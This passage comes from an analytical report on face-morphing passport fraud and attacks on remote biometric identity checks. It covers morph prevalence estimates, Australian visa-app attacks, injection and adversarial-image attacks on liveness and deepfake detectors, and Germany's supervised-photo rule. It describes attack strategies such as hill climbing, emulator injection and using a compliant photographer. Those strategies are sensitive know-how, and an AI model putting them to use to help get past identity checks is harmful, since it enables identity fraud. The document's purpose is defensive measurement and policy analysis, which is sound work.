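By the same reasoning as the rule of three, an agency needs a sample of about 3/(xd) travellers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one morph, where x is the share of travellers with a morph and d is the share of morphs that the detector catches. With the same 72% detection and 1% false alarm rates as before, the sample sizes are:

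| Morphs per million travellers | Travellers to check | False alarms to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,200 | 42 |
| 100 | 42,000 | 420 |
| 10 | 420,000 | 4,200 |

A large border agency could afford the first two. Finding no morphs among 42,000 travellers would rule out the upper part of the range that Grother suggested for attacks on biometric systems in general. The result would apply only to that border and those months, and it would understate how common morphs are if real ones are harder to detect than NIST's. Gangs might also avoid an airport if they knew it was running such a study.

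If a passport stores fingerprints that an official took in person, a second person who travels on it will fail the fingerprint comparison, however good the morph is. Ngan and Grother recommend this comparison for investigating suspicious travellers, but an agency could also run it on a random sample. This would measure something slightly different from a test with a morph detector, because it would miss the accomplice, whose own fingerprints are in the passport, and would catch ordinary impostors who look like the owner. Staff would then have to examine the photos to see which of the people caught had used a morph.

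### Searching the database

An agency can also search its own records for people who seem to appear twice. The Dutch vehicle authority searched its driving-licence photos, which cover about 12 million people, for faces that appeared under more than one identity. Gert Jan de Nijs told the Frontex conference that the search took about ten weeks. After filtering out likely twins, the authority had about 1,800 people left to examine. The cases it had explained by the time he spoke were due to mistakes in earlier applications, twins or look-alikes.

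The 1,800 people are 150 in a million, few enough for staff to examine one by one. But 1,800 is not an upper limit on the number of morphs, because a morph matches both contributors less strongly than a genuine photo would, and a search with a high threshold could miss it. The search can find two residents who share an identity, but it would have missed the Slovenian scheme, in which residents sold identities to Albanian customers who would have had no reason to be in the Slovenian database.

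Checking the same passports with two independent methods would make it possible to estimate how many morphs both missed. Suppose a detector finds 30 morphs and another check, such as fingerprints, finds 20, with six in both groups. The detector has found six of the other check's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the morphs, there are about 100 in total, of which the two methods together have found 44. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate would be too low if both methods tended to find the same clumsy attacks.

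Any of these studies would need to include people who had passed the normal checks. According to Prince, Australia already does something similar on a small scale, reviewing a sample of visa applications above and below its software's thresholds.

Agencies could improve their case counts with little extra work by recording the same facts about each case: whether the morph was in the chip or only on the printed page, who or what noticed it, how they confirmed it, and how many passports they had checked in that period. Slovenia's count nearly does this but lacks the number of passports checked. Without that number, readers can't tell whether 40 morphs came from 10,000 passports or 10 million.

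In *The iMARS Project* (2025), Renée Ong-de Jong of the Dutch interior ministry lists the project's recommendations, which include measuring how important morphing attacks are. By then iMARS had run for four years and produced more than 20 algorithms. Researchers had made a lot of progress on detecting morphs but still could not tell a passport office how many to expect.

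## How attackers respond to defences

The best public record of how attackers adapt comes from Australia's Department of Home Affairs, which takes some visa applications through a phone app. Prince, an acting director at the department, described the attacks in April at NIST's *International Face and Fingerprint Performance Conference 2025*.

### Attacks on an Australian visa app

Applicants use the app on their own phones. It records the photo page of the passport, the photo on the chip if there is one, and up to three live pictures of the applicant's face. Software checks the quality of the pictures and whether a living person is present, and staff review riskier applicants.

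In most cases the department suspects travel or immigration agents, who are paid to file other people's applications. An agent may have a client's photo, but the client may not be there to pose for the camera. If the photo shows the real applicant, the matcher is right to accept it, and the agent only has to get past the quality and liveness checks. So many of these attackers were probably not stealing an identity, unlike the impostors in most laboratory tests.

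Prince graded the methods by difficulty:

| Grade | What attackers did | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | showed the phone a print or a picture on a monitor, and adjusted it until the app accepted it | nothing special |
| Simple | edited the picture first, for example by changing the background or adding a moustache, or put the agent's own photo over the one in the passport | some knowledge and everyday tools |
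| Sophisticated | sent suspected morphs, or used phone emulators with altered images | knowledge and specialist tools |

The agent who covers the passport photo with their own is a living person who matches the picture, so the matcher and the liveness check both produce correct results. The weak point is the document check, as it was with the forged driving licences in the New Jersey case.

The trivial and simple grades both include what Prince calls hill climbing, in which the attacker makes a small change after each failure and keeps whatever helps. Suppose a picture has a 2% chance of passing on the first try, and the attacker's changes add two percentage points after each failure. A laboratory that measured only the first attempt would report 2%, but after ten tries the attacker has a 69% chance of having got in, compared with 18% for someone who repeats the same attempt ten times.

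The sophisticated cases came from emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer. The traveller's face seemed to have been merged into the middle of another person's head, always that of the same man in a yellow shirt. Whenever one of the two photos included glasses, the result had the same thin metal frames with the lower part missing. Prince thought the aim was arguably to meet the app's quality standard while still matching the passport. Unlike in passport morphing, only the traveller needs to match the picture. Staff could see the pattern because someone kept reusing the same man and the same software, which more careful attackers would have varied.

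Even in these cases the department could not be certain that the images were morphs, because it was "lacking ground truth", meaning independent knowledge of what each image was. A laboratory has this knowledge because it made the attacks, but the department relies on the opinions of its staff. They also check samples of applications that scored above and below the software's thresholds and would not normally get a review.

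Such samples can give a rough miss rate. Suppose the app passes 100,000 applications, and staff examine a random 1,000 of them and find five apparent attacks. That suggests about 500 attacks got through, although with only five cases the number could plausibly be anywhere from 160 to 1,170. If the software stopped another 1,500 attacks, it missed about 25% of the total, with a plausible range of 10% to 44%. But if staff recognise only half of the attacks they examine, the best estimate rises to 40%, and they could not detect this error from the sample alone.

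The Australian record is good evidence of the kinds of attack that occur, but Prince gave no counts, so we can't use it to estimate how often they succeed.

### From screens to injected images

The emulator cases were probably injection attacks. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, explains that an attacker would rather inject a deepfake than show it to the camera on a screen, because good liveness detectors easily recognise screens and filming one makes the picture worse. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Carta had argued in 2024 that success at detecting screens motivates attackers to bypass the camera.

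Carta edited CEN/TS 18099, the European specification for testing injection defences, and directs a laboratory that does such tests, so other evidence is needed. CEN/TS 18099 names French, German, Spanish and EU bodies that have identified the "feasibility" of injection attacks, but feasibility does not show how often they happen. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* cites "several examples in the news and in the literature" to justify an international standard.

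Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, found that deepfakes could fool most of the commercial liveness services they tested. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has warned that cheap face-swap tools can defeat banks' remote identity checks, according to SecurityBrief Australia (2025).

News reports are less useful. In the best-known case, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's finance chief. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post, David Yambay of the test laboratory iBeta calls the case a turning point for the industry. But the deepfake fooled a person, so the case is weak evidence of whether a matcher and a liveness detector would have accepted it.

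### Vendors' growth figures

Most of the figures cited for the growth in attacks come from companies that sell defences. Carta's slides cite a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024, from iProov, and a 200% increase in 2023, from the analyst firm Gartner. DuckDuckGoose's *Why Liveness Checks Fail Against Deepfakes*, a vendor's blog post, reports that virtual-camera attacks rose by more than 2,600% in 2024.

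A bank can't work out how many attacks to expect from a percentage increase without the starting number. An increase of 783% turns ten attacks into about 88, or 10,000 into 88,300. A vendor's total can also rise because it signed more customers or improved its detector.

Hill climbing further distorts the vendor's count of attacks. An attacker who gets in on the first try may add nothing to the count, while one who fails nine times and then succeeds adds nine. A vendor with a stronger defence can therefore record more attacks than one with a weaker defence, even when the same people attack both.

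Attacks have probably increased, since face-swap tools have become cheap and easy to use, but the size of the increase is unknown. The forecast of more than four billion attacks by 2028 in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* is even weaker evidence, because it comes from a market report that Biometric Update itself produced with a research firm.

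### The European test for injection defences

France's cybersecurity agency was the first to certify remote identity checks, in 2021, and its scheme required penetration testing with injected images. Work on CEN/TS 18099 began that September and finished in November 2024. According to Carta, the specification covers two kinds of defence. One looks for the method of delivery, such as a tampered camera or an emulator, and the other looks for signs that the images are false. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a detector of the first kind, which tries to recognise when video comes from virtual camera software.

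The test procedure resembles a real attack more closely than a fixed set of images does, because the laboratory searches for a way in. An attack that works once counts as identifying a weakness, and one that the laboratory can repeat counts as exploiting it. The laboratory then rates the attack by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product it required, among other factors, and gives harder attacks more points. Yambay believes that a level 2 test covers attacks worth up to 39 points and a level 3 test those worth up to 49.

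An attack's rating can fall as tools improve. Suppose an attack is rated 45 points today, so only level 3 products have to stop it. If new software makes it easier and its rating drops to 36, it becomes a level 2 attack, and a product that passed level 2 last year may never have been tested against it. The scale keeps its meaning over time, but a certificate reflects only the attack ratings when it was issued.

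The level 4 test that iProov passed at Ingenium adds more time and more complex attacks to the European requirements. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the laboratory spent 40 days on the product and found no injection method that worked, while the product rejected 1.3% of genuine users. This is good evidence that one skilled team could not bypass the product within 40 days, though Carta, whose laboratory does similar work, warns that "a system unvulnerable does not exist". The test doesn't give a miss rate, because the attacks were not a sample of what real attackers would do.

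Rules on injection testing are catching up at different speeds. Biometric Update reports that the European standard for remote identity proofing, ETSI EN 119 461, already requires it. iBeta expects the ISO/IEC version to come out in 2027. *Liveness Detection and Robustness Against Fraud* (Schuckers, 2025) listed injection testing as future work for the FIDO Alliance's certificates. Cameras that cryptographically sign their pictures would make injection much harder, but experts at the European Association for Biometrics don't expect them to become compulsory soon.

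### Live face swaps against gesture checks

A recorded video can't respond to an active check's random requests, such as turning the head or covering part of the face, but a live face swap can because it copies the movements of the person behind it. The requests are still useful if the swap produces visible errors during those movements.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this with six volunteers, who recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 sessions with a live face swap fed in through a virtual camera. The researchers made the swaps with two publicly available tools. In one, called tool B here, they switched on a setting that helps it cope with hands in front of the face. A detector that had not been trained on images from either tool scored each session.

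The results are given as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.878 when volunteers held still and averaged 0.988 across the gestures. The gestures therefore cut the share of pairs that the detector ranked wrongly from about one in eight to about one in 80.

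The gain varied with the gesture and the tool:

| What the user did | AUC, tool A | AUC, tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Held still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

With tool B, attacks were harder to detect when the attacker covered their face than when they held still. An earlier study found that covering the face with a hand helped expose swaps made with older tools, so the gesture may now help to hide a swap. The evidence is only suggestive, because Firc and colleagues didn't run tool B with the setting off, and this was the only one of the eight comparisons with holding still whose 95% interval excluded zero. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in three.

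The swaps also added a delay, with the median action taking 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 4.0 with tool A and 3.6 with tool B. The delay was most useful for detecting swaps when users covered their faces. Tool B may have hidden the visual errors in those cases but still been detectable because it was slow. Faster computers would shrink the delay, so an operator would have to keep measuring it.

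The complete system missed two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. These figures exclude sessions that ran out of time. Counting them would probably raise the share of genuine users rejected and lower the share of attacks missed.

### Images optimised to fool a detector

Off-the-shelf face swaps are designed to look good to people. An attacker can also alter an image to get a low suspicion score from a detector. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) calls attacks that need a full copy of the target detector largely unrealistic, and notes that attackers often can't send a product the many queries that other methods require. Hill climbing on the Australian app was a query attack done by hand, presumably with far fewer attempts than those methods use. The remaining option is transfer, in which the attacker optimises the image against a detector they have and hopes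 it also fools the target.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how often adversarial images made with one detector (the source) fool another (the target), using 60 detectors. With the most successful source for each target, excluding sources with the same network design and training data as the target, attacks succeeded 64% of the time on average. The researchers argue that the usual practice of averaging over sources understates the danger. If images made with three different sources fool a target 5%, 10% and 75% of the time, the average is 30%, but an attacker who uses the third succeeds 75% of the time. A real attacker might not know which source to choose, so 64% is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

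*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) reports a similar weakness in seven detectors published in 2024 and 2025. One held up best against known attacks, but the others did very badly, and some became no better than guessing. The papers that introduced these detectors did not include tests against the attacks, which were already public.

Results on fixed images look very different. Balykin, Polevoda and colleagues at ID R&D, the company that did well on prints in NIST's test, trained one detector for both physical and digital attacks (*Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection*, 2025). The detector's average error on a public benchmark was 2.1%.

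| Experiment | What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balykin and colleagues | nothing, the images were fixed | 2.1% average error |
| Firc and colleagues | used ready-made live face swaps | 2 of 72 attacks missed |
| Mamede and colleagues | optimised images against other detectors | 64% success, best source |

Adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap, because the detectors and images also differed. Measuring its effect would require attacking the same detector with ordinary images and then with optimised ones. Pixel-level changes like these usually need injection, because printing or filming would blur them. A device check that detects a virtual camera can therefore stop an image that would have fooled the detector.

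Combining checks also makes optimisation harder. In *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out that liveness detectors catch many images optimised only to fool a matcher. Changes that raise the match score can make the image look less like a live face. Their method optimises against both checks at once, and it did better than earlier attacks in tests on pairs of images from two public collections. Attackers can therefore fool both checks together, at least on research models, but this is harder than fooling either one alone.

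Work on morphs has gone less far in this direction. *StableMorph* (2025) notes that many morph detectors treat poor image quality as a sign of morphing, and describes morphs of higher quality than the genuine photos they were made from. These would probably mislead such a detector, but the method aims for quality in general and isn't tuned to any one product. The paper doesn't give the miss rate against an attacker who can test morphs on the detector in advance, which is also missing from the NIST and Bologna tests.

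Defenders can retrain their detectors as new morphs appear. However, according to Biometric Update, Guido Borghi told a workshop in May 2026 that systems which learn continually tend to forget what they learned earlier. An attacker could then go back to an old method.

### Are fixed tests enough for lazy attackers?

Someone could reasonably object that few criminals optimise their images. Much of what Prince saw was crude, and reflections or computer icons gave some of the pictures away. A thief with a stolen phone gets only a few tries, using pictures from an office printer. On this view, testing with a fixed set of prints, screens and masks covers nearly all the real risk, and research on optimised images is a distraction.

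The objection is right about phones and about the value of basic tests. One system in the first Homeland Security test missed 88% of prints and screens, a weakness that can be found without an adaptive attacker. But crude attacks are the easiest to notice, so they will dominate any list of discovered attacks. The Australian agents also adapted even when their tools were trivial.

Lazy attackers also change methods when the easy one stops paying. Some researchers model this with game theory, as *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020) describes. Suppose an agent earns $50 for each accepted application and each attempt costs $1 of the agent's time:

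| Method | Success per attempt | Set-up cost | Profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture on a screen, old detector | 40% | none | $19 |
| Picture on a screen, new detector | 2% | none | $0 |
| Injection | 30% | $1,000 | $14 |

With the old detector, the agent has no reason to use injection. With the new one, injection pays for itself after 72 attempts. A single traveller would give up, but an agent with 200 clients would switch and earn $1,800. In a test with screens, the miss rate would fall from 40% to 2%, but the number of fraudulent applications accepted would fall only from 80 to 60.

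The numbers are invented, but the reasoning suggests that fixed tests are inadequate for services that professionals can attack remotely and repeatedly, such as visa apps and bank sign-ups. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics similarly describe presentation attacks as mostly manual and small in scale, and injection attacks as repeatable in volume.

Buyers still tend to require a fixed certification level. Biometric Update's *Australia plans biometric liveness detection refresh for national digital ID* describes a purchase for myID, an identity app with up to 14 million users, that requires liveness detection certified to at least Level B, the middle of the three levels. The current product dates from 2021, so attackers have had about five years to study it. Buyers could also pay a laboratory to attack the installed version every year, changing its methods after each failure,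 and to report how many days it took to get past the liveness check.

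## Supervised passport photos and other changes of procedure

A passport office can keep out morphs without having to detect them if it takes the photos itself, because an accomplice photographed by an official can't hand in a blended picture. Germany, where an office had issued a passport with the activists' morph in 2018, adopted a partial version of this procedure in 2020 and put it into force in 2025. The German case is well documented, except for whether the number of morphs fell.

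### A compromise with the photographers

Under the old rules, Germans could photograph themselves against a white wall with a self-timer and submit the result, according to *Passport photos at passport offices only?* by Fraunhofer IGD, a German research institute. In August 2020 the federal government (Bundesregierung) sent parliament a bill to end this, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Sicherheit im Pass-, Ausweis- und ausländerrechtlichen Dokumentenwesen*. The government argued that nobody could reliably check photos for morphing, especially after printing and scanning. It also said that in some municipalities up to 60% of submitted photos broke the quality rules for face recognition, and that the offices had used them anyway.

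The government considered allowing only photos taken at the office, which it thought would be the most secure option, but rejected the idea because of the economic effect on photo shops. Applicants would instead choose between the office and a private photographer who sends the file electronically.

Experts disagreed about this compromise at a parliamentary hearing in October 2020, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 103. Sitzung* (2020). Roland Appel, a consultant who defended private photo booth makers, called the bill inconsistent because nobody could rule out manipulation in a studio or in the cloud. Georg Borges, a law professor, supported the aim but wondered why a foreign terrorist would want a German passport when a foreign one would work just as well. Christoph Busch wanted printed photos to end as soon as possible. To his knowledge, morphs could beat every face recognition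 product in use at the Schengen border.

The Bundestag passed the law on 5 November 2020, and the Bundesrat, the states' chamber, approved it three weeks later (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Sicherheit im Pass-, Ausweis- und ausländerrechtlichen Dokumentenwesen*, 2020). The photo rule took effect only on 1 May 2025. German offices process about 11 million photos a year for passports and identity cards, so they handled roughly 50 million under the old rule in the meantime.

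Photographers kept objecting. The chambers of commerce say in a DIHK position paper that passport photos account for up to half of many specialist shops' revenue and that around 1,500 jobs may be affected.

### What the rule allows

Offices no longer accept photos that applicants took themselves, photos from apps or photos from booths outside the offices, according to a municipal notice from Stockstadt (2025). BMI's *Current topics of Federal Ministry of the Interior* explains that a studio uploads the picture to a secure cloud and gives the customer a printed code, which the office uses to download the picture.

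For photos taken on site, the state-owned printing company Bundesdruckerei developed a device called PointID. It records a one-second video, picks the best of up to 30 images and checks both face and fingerprints for presentation attacks. In October 2025, Biometric Update reported that Bundesdruckerei had installed it at about 5,500 locations. Municipalities can also buy devices from other companies.

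DATABUND (2025), an industry association with an interest in the dispute, complained that the state printer could not equip every office in time for the start, in an open letter titled *BMI muss gezieltes Vorgehen gegen Privatwirtschaft beenden!* The ministry let offices accept paper photos under certain conditions until 31 July. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, certifies the capture devices. Between May and October 2025 it received 18 applications from five vendors and finished 14 of them. But one device, PointID, got its certificate only on 18 February 2026, more than nine months after the rule took effect, according to an answer in the Abgeordnetenhaus Berlin, the city's parliament. Applicants therefore used PointID before the agency had certified it, though this doesn't mean that the device was insecure.

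Biometric Update reports that in August 2025 offices took about half of the photos on site, and the other half came from a digital camera, a scan or the cloud. The Bundesregierung's *Auswirkungen der verpflichtenden Nutzung von elektronischen Lichtbildern im Passwesen und dem PointID-System* (2026), the government's answer to a question from Green members of parliament, gives newer figures. About 4,950 of 6,500 office locations had PointID, which took roughly 32% of photos, and about 40% came through the cloud. If these shares cover the same photos, other companies' devices took the remaining 28%, and offices now take about 60% of photos themselves.

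The rule has not necessarily removed 60% of the risk, because honest applicants choose the cheaper or more convenient route, whereas an attacker chooses the weaker one, which is now the studio. The attacker must either register as a photographer, which requires proof of identity, or find one who will upload a morph. There were 45,000 photo studios according to the government's bill, and a gang needs only one. A gang that charges €15,000 per passport, as in the Slovenian case, could pay a photographer well.

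Still, this is harder than printing a picture from a free app. The photographer risks prosecution and the loss of the business, and if the office records which studio sent each photo, one discovered morph could lead police to all the others from that studio. Ngan and Grother count certified photographers' photos as supervised capture if the photographers are trained and vetted and work at places such as town halls or post offices. They list other certified photographers among the less trustworthy methods.

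### What it costs

A photo at the office costs €6. The Green members of parliament put the usual studio price at €10 to €30 and pointed out that people who used to take their own photos now pay at least €6 more. Some municipalities tell parents that PointID doesn't suit children under six, though the government says staff can help with small children.

The government's bill put the cost of equipping nearly every office at €171 million over five years, during which it expected offices to issue 57 million documents. The cost of preventing each morph depends on how many applications contain one, which is unknown. If the rule stopped every morph, each would cost €300,000 to prevent at a rate of ten per million applications, or €3,000 at 1,000 per million. The equipment also improves photo quality and saves some people a second appointment, so only part of the cost should be attributed to preventing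 morphs.

### No count before or after

The government promised in its bill to ask the states every year whether they had found any morphs, and to review the rule after five years. It would consider the goal achieved if nobody detected a morph in a document issued after the change. This is a poor test, because a country that never looked for morphs would pass it.

The Green members of parliament asked how many morphs the government knew of in German documents from 2020 to March 2026, but the government had no such data. Police statistics count suspected morphs together with all other document forgery, which came to 87,652 cases in 2024 and 87,969 in 2025. These totals fell by 20% between 2022 and 2023 without any change in the photo rule, so morphs would have to number in the thousands to show up in them.

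The evidence from before the law is no better. The Landesregierung Sachsen-Anhalt's *Mit „Morphing“ und auf andere Weise ge- und verfälschte Personaldokumente* (2020) reports that neither police nor registration offices in that state knew of any completed or attempted morph from 2014 to 2019, but neither kept searchable records of morphing.

The case for the rule therefore rests on how it works rather than on a measured fall in morphing. The mechanism is decent evidence for photos taken in front of an official, because an attacker submitting a morph there would have to fool a liveness check in plain view or corrupt the official. It is much weaker evidence for the 40% of photos that come through the cloud.

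### Why old passports matter for ten years

German passports are valid for up to ten years, and the new rule doesn't affect those already issued. If offices issue about the same number every year, a tenth of the passports that were valid at the change would expire each year. In early December 2026, 19 months after the change, about 84% of German passports would still predate it.

At an airport, the share of travellers whose photo could be a submitted one falls more slowly, because many carry passports from other countries. The last column assumes that 40% of travellers have German passports and that the rest come from countries that still accept submitted photos:

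| Years after the change | German passports issued under the old rule | Travellers with a passport from the old rule or from another country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 92% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 0% | 60% |

Children's passports last six years, so the real German share falls a little faster. But a morph that an accomplice submitted on paper in July 2025 could remain usable until July 2035, almost 15 years after the Bundestag voted. A gang can also switch to a country with looser rules, a problem Borges raised by asking about foreign terrorists. Busch told the same hearing that border controls would need morph detectors anyway, for older passports and for travellers from outside the EU.

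The slow turnover offers a way to measure the rule's effect. After two years, a fifth of German passports will date from after the change. If the rule had no effect, about a fifth of the morphs then found in German passports should be in new ones, and the chance that 14 morphs would all be in older passports would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Police would only have to record the issue date of each passport in which they find a morph. The test assumes that they are as likely to notice a morph in a new passport as in an old one.

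### Searching old photos at renewal

An agency that still accepts submitted photos can compare each new one with its records. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, tested this with records of 1.6 million people and 21,393 morphs, keeping only the morphs that fooled several matchers. They searched the records for faces similar to each photo and trained a small neural network on the two highest similarity scores.

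Suppose a genuine renewal photo scores 92 against the applicant's old photo and 35 against the most similar stranger. A morph might score 70 against the applicant and, if the second person is also on file, 66 against them. The network learns to flag the second pattern. These scores are invented, but the best detection rates in the test were:

| Photos on file | Morphs caught at 1 false alarm in 1,000 | Morphs caught at 1 false alarm in 100 |
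|---|---|---|
| Several of the applicant | 83% | 98% |
| One of the applicant and one of the second person | 74% | 92% |
| One of the applicant only | 65% | 77% |
| None of the applicant | 0.2% | not reported |

The result in the first row is better than those of many differential detectors in NIST's test at the time, but it was obtained under favourable conditions. The photos were good portraits from immigration offices, and every morph was an equal blend made with one tool. An attacker could weight the morph towards the applicant, which would bring its score closer to a genuine one, but unequal blends match both people much less often.

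Recruiting an accomplice who has never had a passport would be easier. The search then has no earlier photo of the applicant to compare with, so it catches almost no morphs. It also fails if the photo on file is itself a morph, since submitting a similar morph would look like an ordinary renewal.

If Germany applied this check to 11 million renewals a year, it would wrongly flag 11,000 people at the stricter setting and 110,000 at the looser one. The check would also reduce privacy, because it would require a searchable national collection of faces, whereas German offices now keep photos in their own registers.

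Supervised photos make a simpler check possible. When someone renews at the counter, the office has a trusted new photo and usually the old one, and could compare the two. A low similarity score might expose a morph that had been in use for years. These checks would also give Germany an estimate of how many morphs the old system let through. The estimate would probably be too low, because an accomplice could avoid the check by going to a studio or not renewing.

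### Fingerprints as the second check

In 2020 Busch told the Bundestag that comparing a traveller's fingerprints with those in the passport was, for the time being, the only sure way to tie a passport to one person. The standard border check did not include this comparison, and Busch proposed it for suspicious cases at a second inspection.

Used this way, fingerprints would solve much of the false alarm problem. If a fingerprint check takes one minute, clearing 10,000 false alarms would take about 170 hours instead of the 1,700 estimated earlier, and most honest travellers could continue without anyone judging their photo.

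The attacker would next try a passport from a country that stores no fingerprints, or an artificial fingertip, which is hard to use with an officer watching. The burden on the public starts at the application, where everyone has to give a second biometric. The government estimated in its bill that taking prints would add two minutes per person.

### Checks after the traveller has left

Mei Ngan suggests running differential detectors behind the scenes at gates. This avoids delaying anyone, but an investigation afterwards may come too late. The Slovenian gang's customers each needed the passport for only one journey, so an alarm the next morning could help police find the accomplice but wouldn't stop the traveller. Staff would also lose the chance to take a new photo of the traveller for comparison. They could put the passport on an alert list, which would work against people who travel on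 it repeatedly.

An attacker who knew about the check would use each passport only once or queue for an officer instead of a gate. The check would not delay honest travellers, but the agency would have to keep the images of everyone it wrongly flagged, and those people would not know they were under investigation.

### Photo booths

Requiring everyone to visit an office is hard on people who live far from one. A booth can send the photo directly to the agency, so that the applicant never handles the file. Ngan and Grother consider a booth photo less trustworthy than a supervised one. They recommend hardware that prevents tampering and uploads, and a liveness check good enough to catch someone holding up a tablet with a morph on it.

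At an unattended booth, a morphing attack therefore becomes a presentation attack, because the attacker has to get a morph past the camera by showing it on a screen or wearing it as a mask. The Homeland Security tests showed that some products make this harder than others.

Germany requires that someone can observe its capture devices at all times. According to Biometric Update, Stefan Pahmeier of Speed Biometrics, which sells such devices, told the 2025 workshop that this rule excluded many of the lobbies and waiting areas with room for them. Marcos Kramer of ME Group, which makes booths for unsupervised use, said there that security comes from combining the process with human controls. An agency that wants booths in places without staff could require a stronger liveness test than certification usually involves, including morphs shown on good screens. It could also call in a random sample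 of booth users for a new photo at an office.

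## Who reports attacks and who has reasons not to

When members of the German parliament asked how many morphs had been found in German documents since 2020, the government had no figure. Such a gap can arise because nobody noticed the attacks, because somebody noticed them and kept quiet, or because nobody was required to record them. The documentary evidence mostly supports the first and third explanations, although passport offices, border police, banks and vendors all have a reason to keep quiet, since a long list of successful attacks would embarrass them.

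The three causes multiply:

attacks published = attacks made × share noticed × share recorded × share published

Suppose criminals submit 1,000 morphs and staff notice 6% of them, the share of people in the campus experiment who found something odd about a morph unprompted. If offices record half of those and publish half of their records, the public hears of 15. If offices recorded and published every morph staff noticed, the public would hear of 60. A detector that caught 72% would raise the number to 180, even with the original rates of recording and publishing. Those two rates are invented, but offices would have to lose or suppress 94% of the morphs they notice to reduce the number the public hears of by as large a proportion as poor detection does.

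### Passport offices and border police

There is good evidence that passport office staff miss most morphs and that, at least in Germany, police statistics don't separately count the ones they catch. Nothing in the German records suggests that anyone is hiding known cases. But the incentives are poor, because Germany will judge its new photo rule by whether anyone detects a morph in a newer document, so an office that looks hard for morphs can only make the rule look less effective.

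Border police notice more cases, and some have discussed them publicly. The Slovenian airport police told a conference the route, the prices and the number of cases. But as of 2019 there was no central database, so police forces may know of cases that the public doesn't, even if no one decided to conceal them.

The clearest example of secrecy at the border involves a defence against morphing. Christoph Busch told Science Norway that a company was building his group's morph detector into automated gates, but the company's name and the location were business secrets. Keeping the location secret may help security, because a gang that knew which gates had the detector could use others. But outsiders then don't know which agency to ask how many morphs the detector found.

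### Anonymous tests and the vendors who come forward

Vendors have the strongest commercial reasons to be selective about what they report. For example, the US Department of Homeland Security publishes its test results under aliases such as "PAD-P 9", and each vendor can decide whether to reveal its own.

| Test | Systems tested | Who came forward |
|---|---|---|
| First test, all three tracks | 49 (12 document checkers, 16 matchers, 21 liveness detectors) | 4 companies |
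| Second test, selfie matching | 16 | 4 of the 5 companies that met every goal |
| Second test, document checks | 7 | 2 companies |
| Second test, liveness detection | 18 | 5 companies, with 7 systems |

According to Biometric Update, the four companies from the first test were Paravision, ID R&D, Idemia and HyperVerge. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* covers the selfie track of the second. Of the 16 systems there, 11 missed at least one goal, but a buyer who heard only from the four successful vendors would conclude that every system met them all. Only one of the other 12 systems did, so if a vendor admits to being one of those 12 but won't give its alias, the odds are 11 to 1 that its system missed at least one goal.

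By March 2026, only three companies had come forward from the liveness track, as Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports. They were Identy.io, Paravision and Idemia, which had three of the best results. Aware and Incode came forward as well, each with one active and one passive system, so it isn't only the winners who speak up. But companies choose which of their results to stress:

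- Aware announced that its active system had stopped every attack in classes A and B, Biometric Update reports. Identy.io's was the only system to stop every attack in the test, so Aware's must have missed some in class C.
- Incode announced that its passive system had the second-lowest attack miss rate. That still meant missing roughly 14% of attacks.
- Incode also claimed success in the document track, where its software rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents. It accepted 13.8% of the fakes, or about one in seven.

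None of these announcements is false, although Identy.io's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), refers to "all 18 vendors" when there were 18 systems and at least two companies entered two each. The release also warns that injection attacks, which a liveness test doesn't measure, are growing fast.

Winners can also benefit from announcing their results first. Idemia announced its top score in the first liveness test before the department had published the anonymised results, according to Biometric Update. Until then, other companies and buyers had only Idemia's account.

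Testers can name every developer, as NIST did in its 2023 test of passive liveness detectors. It named all 45, including those whose software missed every attack of some types. The comparison with tests of products on sale isn't quite fair, because Ngan and colleagues call the software prototypes, and a bad score harms a vendor less for a prototype.

The department defends its approach by arguing that testing helps the industry improve. In a statement published in HSToday's *Facial Recognition Tech Challenges Are Accelerating Long-Term Results, S&T Says*, it says it can bring competitors together because it has no competing interest. It also suggests that matchers did best in the first test because the government had been testing them and giving developers feedback for decades, which it had not done for liveness detectors and document checkers. This is a good argument for testing but a weak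 one for anonymity, because NIST publishes developers' names next to their error rates when it tests matchers.

A better argument is that a named list would help criminals. For example, a fraudster who knew which system missed 88% of screens and printouts could look for the banks that use it. However, the consumer organisations that test phones with printed photos name the models that fail, and that weakness is just as easy to exploit. The department could tell buyers the names privately, or publish them after giving vendors a year to fix the problem.

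### The document results that stayed private

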